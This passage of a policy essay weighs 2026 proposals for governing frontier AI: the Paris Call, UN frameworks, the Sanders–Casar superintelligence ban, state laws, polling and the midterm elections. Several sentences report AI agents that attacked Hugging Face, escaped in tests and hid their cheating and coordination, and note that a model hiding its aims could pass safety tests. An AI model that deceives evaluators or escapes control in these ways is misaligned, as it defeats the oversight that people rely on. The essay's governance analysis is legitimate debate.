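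Altman and Amodei had called about a week earlier for companies to "pace the frontier". Both told the council that their companies would release new models more slowly if they recognised a threat, and Amodei promised to slow down "as much as necessary" to make each released system safe. Under this promise, each company judges the danger, decides how long to delay and may keep developing models in the meantime. The promise rules out little, as both companies showed by releasing new models in the week between the appeal and the briefing.

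Altman added that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and did not feel that a race would prevent it from doing so again. Amodei argued that companies still need an agreement because the risks extend beyond any one company, whatever Anthropic does. The two positions are compatible, since a company could deal with a single faulty model by slowing down alone, but a problem that takes years to solve would require rules that also bind its rivals.

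UN Secretary-General António Guterres uses the idea more strictly. He called for "responsible pacing" in September, and two months later he said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that might require a halt to any progress towards superintelligence, since Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it. But Guterres says he does not want to stop innovation, and he has proposed no speed limit. People who support "pacing" may therefore be agreeing to anything from a delayed product launch to something close to the campaigners' prohibition.

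### What the Paris signatories promised

On 9 November six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the September call, so the main new signatories were the companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and five smaller developers. Four civil society groups also signed, including Bengio's research organisation LawZero.

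The first-day list of supporters in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not include the governments of the United States, China or Britain. It also omits Google, Meta, every Chinese developer and Elon Musk's AI company, although Musk had joined Altman and Amodei in calling for a slowdown in September. Two weeks after the declaration, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. If he was counting in the same way, the number of governments had tripled while only one more company had joined.

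None of the text binds anyone in law, but some promises are firmer than others.

| Subject | Wording | What would count as breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" it | Hard to say, because the promise sets no date |
| Results of evaluations | Signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | Publishing nothing, although signatories may disagree about what is sensitive |
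| A shared public repository | It "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarks and results of stress tests | Leaving it empty, since no particular content is required |
| Safety standards | Signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Ignoring such a standard, where one exists |

The promise to publish findings is probably the most useful of these, because outsiders can see whether a company has published anything. The tougher-sounding promise of strict compliance depends on governments for its force. A company may already have to meet any demanding standards that national authorities have set, and it has nothing to comply with if they have set none.

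The declaration improves on the September call in one respect. Its safety standards would apply throughout a model's life, with official oversight and independent evaluation, so they could cover the tests in which agents escaped. It also lists loss of control as a risk to manage, along with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, replied that the declaration lacks enforcement power. That is a fair description of the text, but the commitments could still matter if governments wrote them into law, or if customers and journalists held the companies to them.

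### A framework within a year

In mid-September Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", quoted in AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked governments to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. The agency report in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

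The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot implement these alone. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that companies should be accountable for AI in the way that makers of aircraft and medicines are accountable for their products, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

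The request is milder than its deadline suggests. From Bridgetown, Guterres called on states to "begin discussions", which they could do without finishing anything. A framework of principles is also much weaker than a treaty. In the same speech to the council, but on lethal autonomous weapons, he repeated his demand for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument. If governments meet his date, they will have agreed on principles almost a year after the Red Lines campaign's deadline for enforceable prohibitions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the matter.

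His best argument for working through the UN is that most countries have no other way to take part in discussions about AI. He said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held in Geneva in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the same complaint on behalf of small states, which often have no say in rules that affect them.

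Mottley also suggested how a small state might get some control. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and said it should be "a condition of the sale". In a video message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

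Governments could give a voluntary declaration some force without American or Chinese consent by setting conditions on access to their markets. A company could hardly ignore the European Union, but it might leave a market as small as Barbados. Conditions of sale also work best on products. If a company used its most capable model only inside its own laboratory, to build the next one, these governments would have no sale to block. This is a serious gap if recursive self-improvement is the main danger.

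### What a new institution would do

The September signatories did not settle what kind of institution they wanted. Debate draws on three existing bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the physics laboratory CERN. The signatories' wording adds the idea of a body that calls states together in an emergency.

An inspectorate would check what governments and companies report, as IAEA inspectors do when they verify that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, argues that governments created the IAEA because nuclear technology had exposed the limits of national regulation, and that AI now requires its own institution for the same reason. The post contends that national rules and voluntary company commitments leave a gap that no single state or industry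 group can close. It starts from China's formal proposal for such an institution in July 2025, the first by a major power. China's absence from the September call therefore does not show that it opposes international oversight.

AI inspectors could count chips, as in MIRI's draft treaty, or test models. Testing is less certain because a model's score, unlike the weight of a uranium sample, depends partly on how skilfully the tester draws out the model's abilities. Inspectors would need agreed methods before they could credibly accuse anyone of a breach, which is a good reason to work on standards first.

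A scientific panel gives governments a common account of the evidence and leaves the decisions to them. The IPCC does this for climate change by assessing published research. The equivalent for AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025 and Bengio co-chairs. In its preliminary report in July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, the panel said that safeguards were "unravelling".

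The AI panel has worked much faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments take years. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. The panel would benefit directly if these companies reported incidents and published their test results. Otherwise, it may have to rely on what they choose to reveal.

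A joint laboratory would pool the work itself. At CERN, near Geneva, countries share equipment that few of them could afford alone. Members of an AI version could in principle end the race by building the most advanced models together, but only if they also closed or capped their own projects. Otherwise the laboratory would be one more competitor. CERN publishes its results, but an AI laboratory would be unwise to publish results that explained how to build a dangerous system.

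A laboratory devoted to safety research would raise fewer of these problems, although it would still need access to the companies' best models. Participants in Bridgetown proposed a more modest kind of sharing, in which regional pools of AI processors would give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The pools would spread the benefits of AI but do little to slow its development.

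A convening body would connect measurements of AI capabilities to political decisions. States would agree on a threshold for a dangerous capability, arrange for frontier models to be tested against it, and meet when a model reached it. More states might join because they would not have to agree beforehand on what to do next. But they would then have to negotiate in a crisis, when the country with the new model had the most to lose from a limit.

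The threshold would also be hard to define. States might agree to meet once AI had taken over AI research, for example. Anthropic had reached that point by June 2026 if it means AI writing most of a company's code, but may not have if it means AI designing a successor model without human help. The Security Council could hold an emergency meeting on such a question today, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so a new body would need different voting rules to do more than discuss the problem.

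### Making rules without a treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and negotiations may last years. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology companies' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent.

Koh has already helped develop a method that does not require a new treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other specialists formed the Oxford Process, which produced several statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, including those affecting health care, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement. The experts decided to proceed "in a grassroots way" because other groups working on such rules were "all stalemated", Koh explained in Harvard Law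 School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. The group also planned to take up AI.

The method could suit AI because some relevant law exists. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. An expert statement could explain what this requires of a government whose companies test agents capable of attacking computers abroad. Incident reports would then have a second use, because a government that had received several could hardly claim it did not know. But experts can only interpret the law. They cannot create an inspectorate or set a capability threshold, and a government may ignore an interpretation it dislikes.

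### The charge that standards legitimise the race

Campaigners for a ban accept some of this. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in September but said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions", including a halt to recursive self-improvement. A few days later Mark Brakel, policy director at the same institute, responded to the September call by demanding that companies immediately limit their use of self-improvement.

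These critics mainly complain that standards are too weak and too slow. A more fundamental objection is that, if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, good test results would not show that a model's successors will be safe, and a model that hides its aims might pass every test. An official certificate would still reassure the public and investors, and companies could cite it as a reason to continue development. Governments that had spent years negotiating the tests might also be reluctant to admit that the tests were not enough.

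Supporters of standards can reply that the race is already going on without certificates, so refusing to write rules takes little away from it. No government has agreed to a halt, and tests might produce evidence that changes governments' minds. The July attack became a political event partly because outside investigators could examine what the agents had done and publish an account. Even MIRI's draft treaty relies on continued testing.

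The reply works only if a bad test result has consequences. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, which is partly why people trust their certificates. The September signatories named no test result that would oblige a company to stop, and the safety standards in the Paris declaration depend on what each national authority requires. Until governments agree on such a result, companies can take the tests, publish the scores and still train the next model, whatever the scores are.

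## The case for democratic decisions, and what public attention has changed

Safety tests can estimate how dangerous a model is, but people still have to decide how much danger to accept. Supporters of democratic control want voters and their representatives to make that decision. They argue from consent, legitimacy and the correction of errors, and an objection that weakens one of these arguments may not affect the others.

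### Three arguments for a public decision

The argument from consent is that nobody should expose people to a grave risk without giving them a say. The Statement on Superintelligence relies on it when it calls for "strong public buy-in". Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, quoted that phrase in his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop the construction of new data centres. Consent cannot require everyone to agree, because one objector could then block any technology. Drivers and power stations also put strangers at some risk without asking them, so the argument needs a threshold above which a risk requires permission. People who think the danger from AI is imaginary will say that it falls below that threshold. Delay may also harm people who did not consent to it, such as patients whom a better model would have helped to cure.

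The argument from legitimacy is that company executives have no right to make decisions of this size, even if they would make them well. When Sanders announced the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" reshape the economy and democracy, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Altman conceded much of this when he told the Security Council that laboratories should not decide alone. The argument would apply equally if AI posed no risk of extinction but changed who had work and who held power.

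The third argument is that open debate exposes errors that insiders miss. The July attack partly supports this, since Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it, and outside investigators later corrected early reports of what the agents were trying to do. But these outsiders were security staff and AI researchers with access to the evidence, so their success supports publishing incident reports and letting outside investigators in more than it supports holding a vote.

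### Whether voters are competent to decide

Voters can judge whether a given chance of disaster is worth the expected benefits, though critics say the subject is too technical for the public. Specialists have no special authority on this tradeoff, and they disagree widely about how large the chance is. Few voters could say whether 10²⁴ FLOP is a sensible limit on training, but the legislatures they elect can set up agencies to decide such technical questions, as they have for certifying aircraft.

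Americans seem to want this division of labour. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), adults' top choices for who should determine the development of advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. This supports taking the decision away from the companies, but it is not really a call for referendums. The technical objection weakens the argument from correction more, because people who cannot follow the evidence are unlikely to find the mistakes in it.

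Survey evidence is mixed on another complaint, that public attention is fickle. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in each survey since, most recently in June 2026. In Gallup (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good moved more, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

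The events of the summer of 2026 seem to have changed few minds about AI. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed since March. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Opinion on AI is therefore fairly stable, but how much people think about it rises and falls. A government could rely on the stable opinion when it writes a law, but voters may no longer be paying attention when companies lobby to weaken the law.

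The objection that one electorate cannot speak for the world applies most directly to consent. If Americans vote to allow a dangerous project, they impose the risk on everyone else, whereas a vote to forbid it denies other countries some benefits but creates no new danger for them. One country's voters may therefore have a better claim to refuse a global risk than to accept it on others' behalf. The objection matters less for legitimacy, because a company based in California is subject to American law whatever foreigners think. Having many electorates strengthens the argument from correction, since countries that try different rules can learn from one another's failures.

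Distrust of government is harder to answer. Only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, but Americans have little more confidence in politicians. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view largely unchanged since 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar doubts. Supporters of democratic control can reply that voters can remove a government that regulates badly but cannot remove a company's chief executive. This is sound in principle, though an election might come too late to undo the mistake.

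### Laws, licences and lawsuits

A legislature can use several instruments, which differ mainly in when they take effect and who has to prove what. A prohibition applies to everyone, and prosecutors have to show that someone broke it. Under a licensing system, a company must satisfy officials before it acts, so doubt counts against the company. Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm. Executives who expect to pay have a reason to take care, but liability cannot deter well when the harm would exceed everything the company owns, and it could not be enforced after an extinction. In a discussion of the US elections, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily similarly thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

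Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, combined a prohibition with licensing in the bill they published on 23 September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to:

- ban the development and deployment of superintelligence;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules.

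The regulator would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a scientific board. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

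The definition of superintelligence is broader than the one most campaigners use. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that only equalled people would therefore be illegal. A second test, which resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

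The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read strictly, the deception provision could cover existing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Its effect on ordinary products would depend on how the department and the courts interpreted words like "deceive".

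The bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, whereas the 2025 statement would lift its prohibition once scientists agreed and the public approved. The difference may be small in practice, because a later Congress could repeal the ban. That makes the bill more democratic than MIRI's draft treaty, in which two governments control any amendment, but also less secure, because a few companies with enough influence over one Congress could end the ban.

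Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Some campaigners who share the sponsors' fears did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. Casar said other critics, some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without such a deal.

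The Future of Life Institute's demands overlap with the bill, but the licences the institute proposes would be very hard to obtain. Aguirre wants companies to "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe", and no developer can yet honestly guarantee that for a superintelligence, so the licence would work as a ban. His other demands, such as criminal liability for executives and exclusion from markets, would be more useful to countries that buy AI but do not build it, since they have no laboratories of their own to license.

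### What three American states require

State legislatures have asked for much less, but their bills have become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is a small sum for the companies subject to the act's main duties, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

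Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws give the public more information about what companies are doing. None of them requires a company to ask permission before training a model, so they serve the argument from correction much better than the argument from consent.

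### Lawmakers one at a time, and citizens by lot

ControlAI, whose proposed treaty would ban superintelligence, tries to persuade individual legislators before any bill exists. Its staff brief them in private and ask them to sign a public statement. In June 2026, Miotti counted more than 150 lawmakers across Britain and Canada who had warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits. A backbencher gives up little by signing, but signatures make the subject respectable and give a minister who wants to act some idea of who would vote in favour.

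The number of signatures has been a poor guide to what governments do. ControlAI has more supporters in Britain than in Canada, but Canada's government, unlike Britain's, was among the first to sign the September call and the Paris Call. Neither document asks for the prohibition that the lawmakers endorsed. The campaign may still have influenced ministers in ways that no list of signatories would reveal, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

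Citizens' assemblies are the most direct answer to the objection that the public knows too little, because their members get time to learn. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Members hear from experts with different views, question them, discuss the subject among themselves and write recommendations.

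In November 2023, during the week of the first AI Safety Summit, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI in Britain. Its 11 members, drawn from the public by the Sortition Foundation, attended public events held alongside the summit and then presented their conclusions. They asked for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as scientists, companies and governments, and for a British system that put citizens at the centre of decisions. They also wanted training for people whose work AI would change. A group that small cannot represent a country, and people who enjoyed taking part in a panel may be inclined to recommend more panels.

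Belgium held a larger citizens' panel during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty citizens chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and wrote nine messages to European leaders about AI. Negotiators had already settled the text of the EU's AI Act, and the European Parliament approved it in March, before the citizens had finished, so the panel could influence how officials applied the law but not its contents.

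Neither group was asked to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. An assembly on that question would need members from many countries and a government that had promised to respond to the result. Choosing expert witnesses would also be unusually contentious, since an assembly that heard mostly from MIRI might reach a different conclusion from one that heard mostly from economists.

### What Americans tell pollsters

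Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. In a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter said the pace was right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too quick. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought so in February, even though 16% chose the "not sure" option.

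Small differences between polls mean little. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9–11 May, 71% said "too fast". Three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so on a similar question, so the total must have been below 71%. Events in those three weeks are unlikely to have reassured independents.

The alternatives a pollster offers matter much more. The Future of Life Institute asked about an immediate pause, while *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a poll that asked voters to choose between caution and competition with China. Common Dreams describes a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders and Casar proposal, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll on companies that build superintelligence.

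| Poll | Who answered | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
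| Common Dreams, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The proposal to pause advanced AI until there are safeguards and to ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds agree |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% would stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% would slow down |
| Mousicos, October 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Just over half opposed |

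Almost two-thirds of Americans back a pause when a poll offers no milder option, but fewer than a third choose to stop when they can also choose to slow down. The two polls were nearly a year apart, but the summer's events should if anything have raised support for stopping, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it. On these figures, common standards and pacing have firmer majority support than a halt.

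Pollsters can also influence answers through the examples they give. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked 2,000 adults from 6 to 11 September 2025 whether "AI could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave the development of weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. Only 63% said yes, which is surprising because the question mentions no benefits and saying yes doesn't commit the respondent to any policy.

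Poll questions about policy seldom mention a downside that people would feel. Quinnipiac University's poll mentions a mild one in a single question, where 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre nearby, but only 23% did if it would add $5 to monthly energy bills, and 12% if it would add $50. Support for a halt might fall similarly if pollsters told people that it would reduce their pensions or delay new medicines.

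Campaigning organisations paid for some of these surveys, so their questions deserve a close reading. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative in the survey. Independent pollsters have found majorities almost as large for similar rules, so the general result is probably right.

Survey respondents do not always share the campaigners' fears. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A treaty against loss of control would address the concern that fewer people chose.

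AI also has little influence on how people vote, though they will support strict rules on it if someone proposes them. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said in a discussion reported by Mills that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" in polling after the November elections. But the same respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on.

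### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Two days later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement entitled "The pro-human movement is winning". Chow (2026) argues more cautiously in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats. Hashim (2026) doubts in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided many votes outside some local contests, and Cygnal's figure of 1% supports this view.

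Local ballots are the clearest case of voters deciding about AI directly. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejecting 13 that would have helped it. The exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, concerned a review requirement that also covered other kinds of building. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

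These votes could slow AI down more than any declaration at the United Nations. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. But people voted over electricity bills, water and the look of their town. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" and asked why the country needed more of them. Such a vote applies equally to centres that train frontier models and centres that store photographs, and a company can often build somewhere else.

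The industry's election spending achieved little. The two main networks were made up of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

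The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also favored regulating AI and had campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the industry avoided close races. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

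The election results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by the side that wants more regulation, but Republicans lost almost everywhere that year. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that cryptocurrency groups had the same experience in competitive races. The election did, however, give members of Congress less reason to fear a wave of hostile advertising if they vote for regulation. Altman himself said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

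Candidates also changed their positions during the campaign. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democrats, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. This shows what politicians thought voters wanted, but one governor lost and the other won, so it is unclear whether the shift helped them.

### What passed and what stalled

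The timing of the state laws suggests that the events of 2026 did not cause them. California's law was already in force in January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois's governor signed that state's law in July 2026, but it was probably too far along by then for the attack on Hugging Face to have caused it. Legislators wrote all three laws while AI was a minor subject in national politics.

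Greater public attention had produced no major federal law on frontier AI by early December. The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the FRONTIER Act, a more moderate bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had not passed either. The quickest federal action came after a private warning, without an election or a petition. After Anthropic revealed in April how well its Mythos model could attack computer systems, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of models before release. When the company then released a weaker version to the public, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, which forced Anthropic to disable them, as Miotti recounts.

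Hashim expects that to change. He predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a law with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and official approval of the most powerful models. On the morning after the election, the Democrats seemed likely to hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate. But Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 more senators and 29 more representatives than Hashim's figures give the Democrats. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill because he hates losing and because companies will oppose regulation less. That is possible, but Trump told the UN in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control"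 AI, and a law with international commitments would give him an obvious reason to refuse.

### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for a popular campaign against a dangerous technology is the American nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify the other's compliance. The proposal was simple enough to put to voters directly. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that held them.

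The House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one in October. The next year Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states. Neither superpower adopted the freeze.

Historians still credit the movement with some influence. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of campaigns against nuclear weapons, argues that public pressure in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards negotiation and made his government drop its talk of winning a nuclear war. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also found that the protests helped bring the administration into negotiations. Others give more credit to Reagan's own long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, or to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. The treaty that removed intermediate-range missiles was signed in 1987, when the movement was well past its peak.

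These explanations are compatible. Protest may have made an American president willing to talk, but no agreement followed until the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted one, and American voters had no part in choosing him. Similarly, a campaign in the United States can change what the American government offers China, but it can't make the Chinese government accept.

AI campaigners are in a weaker position than the freeze movement in one respect. In 1982 voters in eight states backed the freeze itself, but the 2026 votes were on data centres, and no state has held a vote on superintelligence. A ballot measure on superintelligence would show whether the majorities in the polls survive an expensive opposing campaign. AI campaigners also have an advantage, because no government depends on a superintelligence yet, whereas the freeze movement was trying to persuade governments that already relied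 on nuclear weapons for their defence.

### Telling better decisions from more laws

If public attention improves policy, supporters of the argument from correction should be able to point to mistakes that someone found and fixed because the public was involved. Counting the bills that pass would not show an improvement, because frightened legislators can pass a bad law quickly, and a law aimed at data centres could raise costs without making any model safer.

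Incident reports are one way to check whether the new state laws work. If they do, companies should tell officials about escaped agents sooner than victims or journalists would have, and officials should respond by changing a rule or stopping a test. Comparing states would reveal little because the same few companies operate in all of them, so researchers would have to compare the years before and after each law, or one country with another.

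Campaigners could test their own methods more rigorously. ControlAI, which has briefed hundreds of lawmakers, could brief others in random order. A few months later, researchers could check whether the lawmakers briefed first understood the subject better than those still waiting, and whether they proposed more precise amendments or merely signed more statements. Organisers of citizens' assemblies could run several on the same question with different expert witnesses. If the assemblies reached similar conclusions, critics would find it harder to say that the organisers had steered them.

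The most demanding test would require supporters of a law to say beforehand what it should achieve and by when. For a temporary ban on data centres, they might predict that less computing power would go into training frontier models worldwide. If the computing power moved to another state or to the Gulf, voters would have got the law they wanted without reducing the risk.

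## The case against international limits

Opponents of international limits disagree about how dangerous AI is and have different reasons for their opposition. President Trump calls the danger a hoax, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people would probably lose control of AI that improved itself at full speed. Neither wants a treaty to halt development. Other critics say that a halt would address the wrong problem, cause deaths or give someone too much power. Rebutting one of these arguments may not rebut the rest, and higher estimates of the risk would weaken some of them much more than others.

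### National advantage

Trump rejected calls for international regulation of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and that the Department of Justice would keep watch on the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also said that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, ABC News reported. Before the speech, he had written on social media that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

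Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the case to the Security Council in more conventional terms. He saw no grounds for a pause or new global institutions, and wanted each country to make its own rules and learn to understand and use the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. The policy predates the September speeches. In June, Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, offered other governments "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies in which each contributes to new breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

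A legislature can fix a bad national law within a year, but amending a treaty may require a rival country's consent. A government that believes its rival would use AI to dominate others also has good reason to want to stay ahead.

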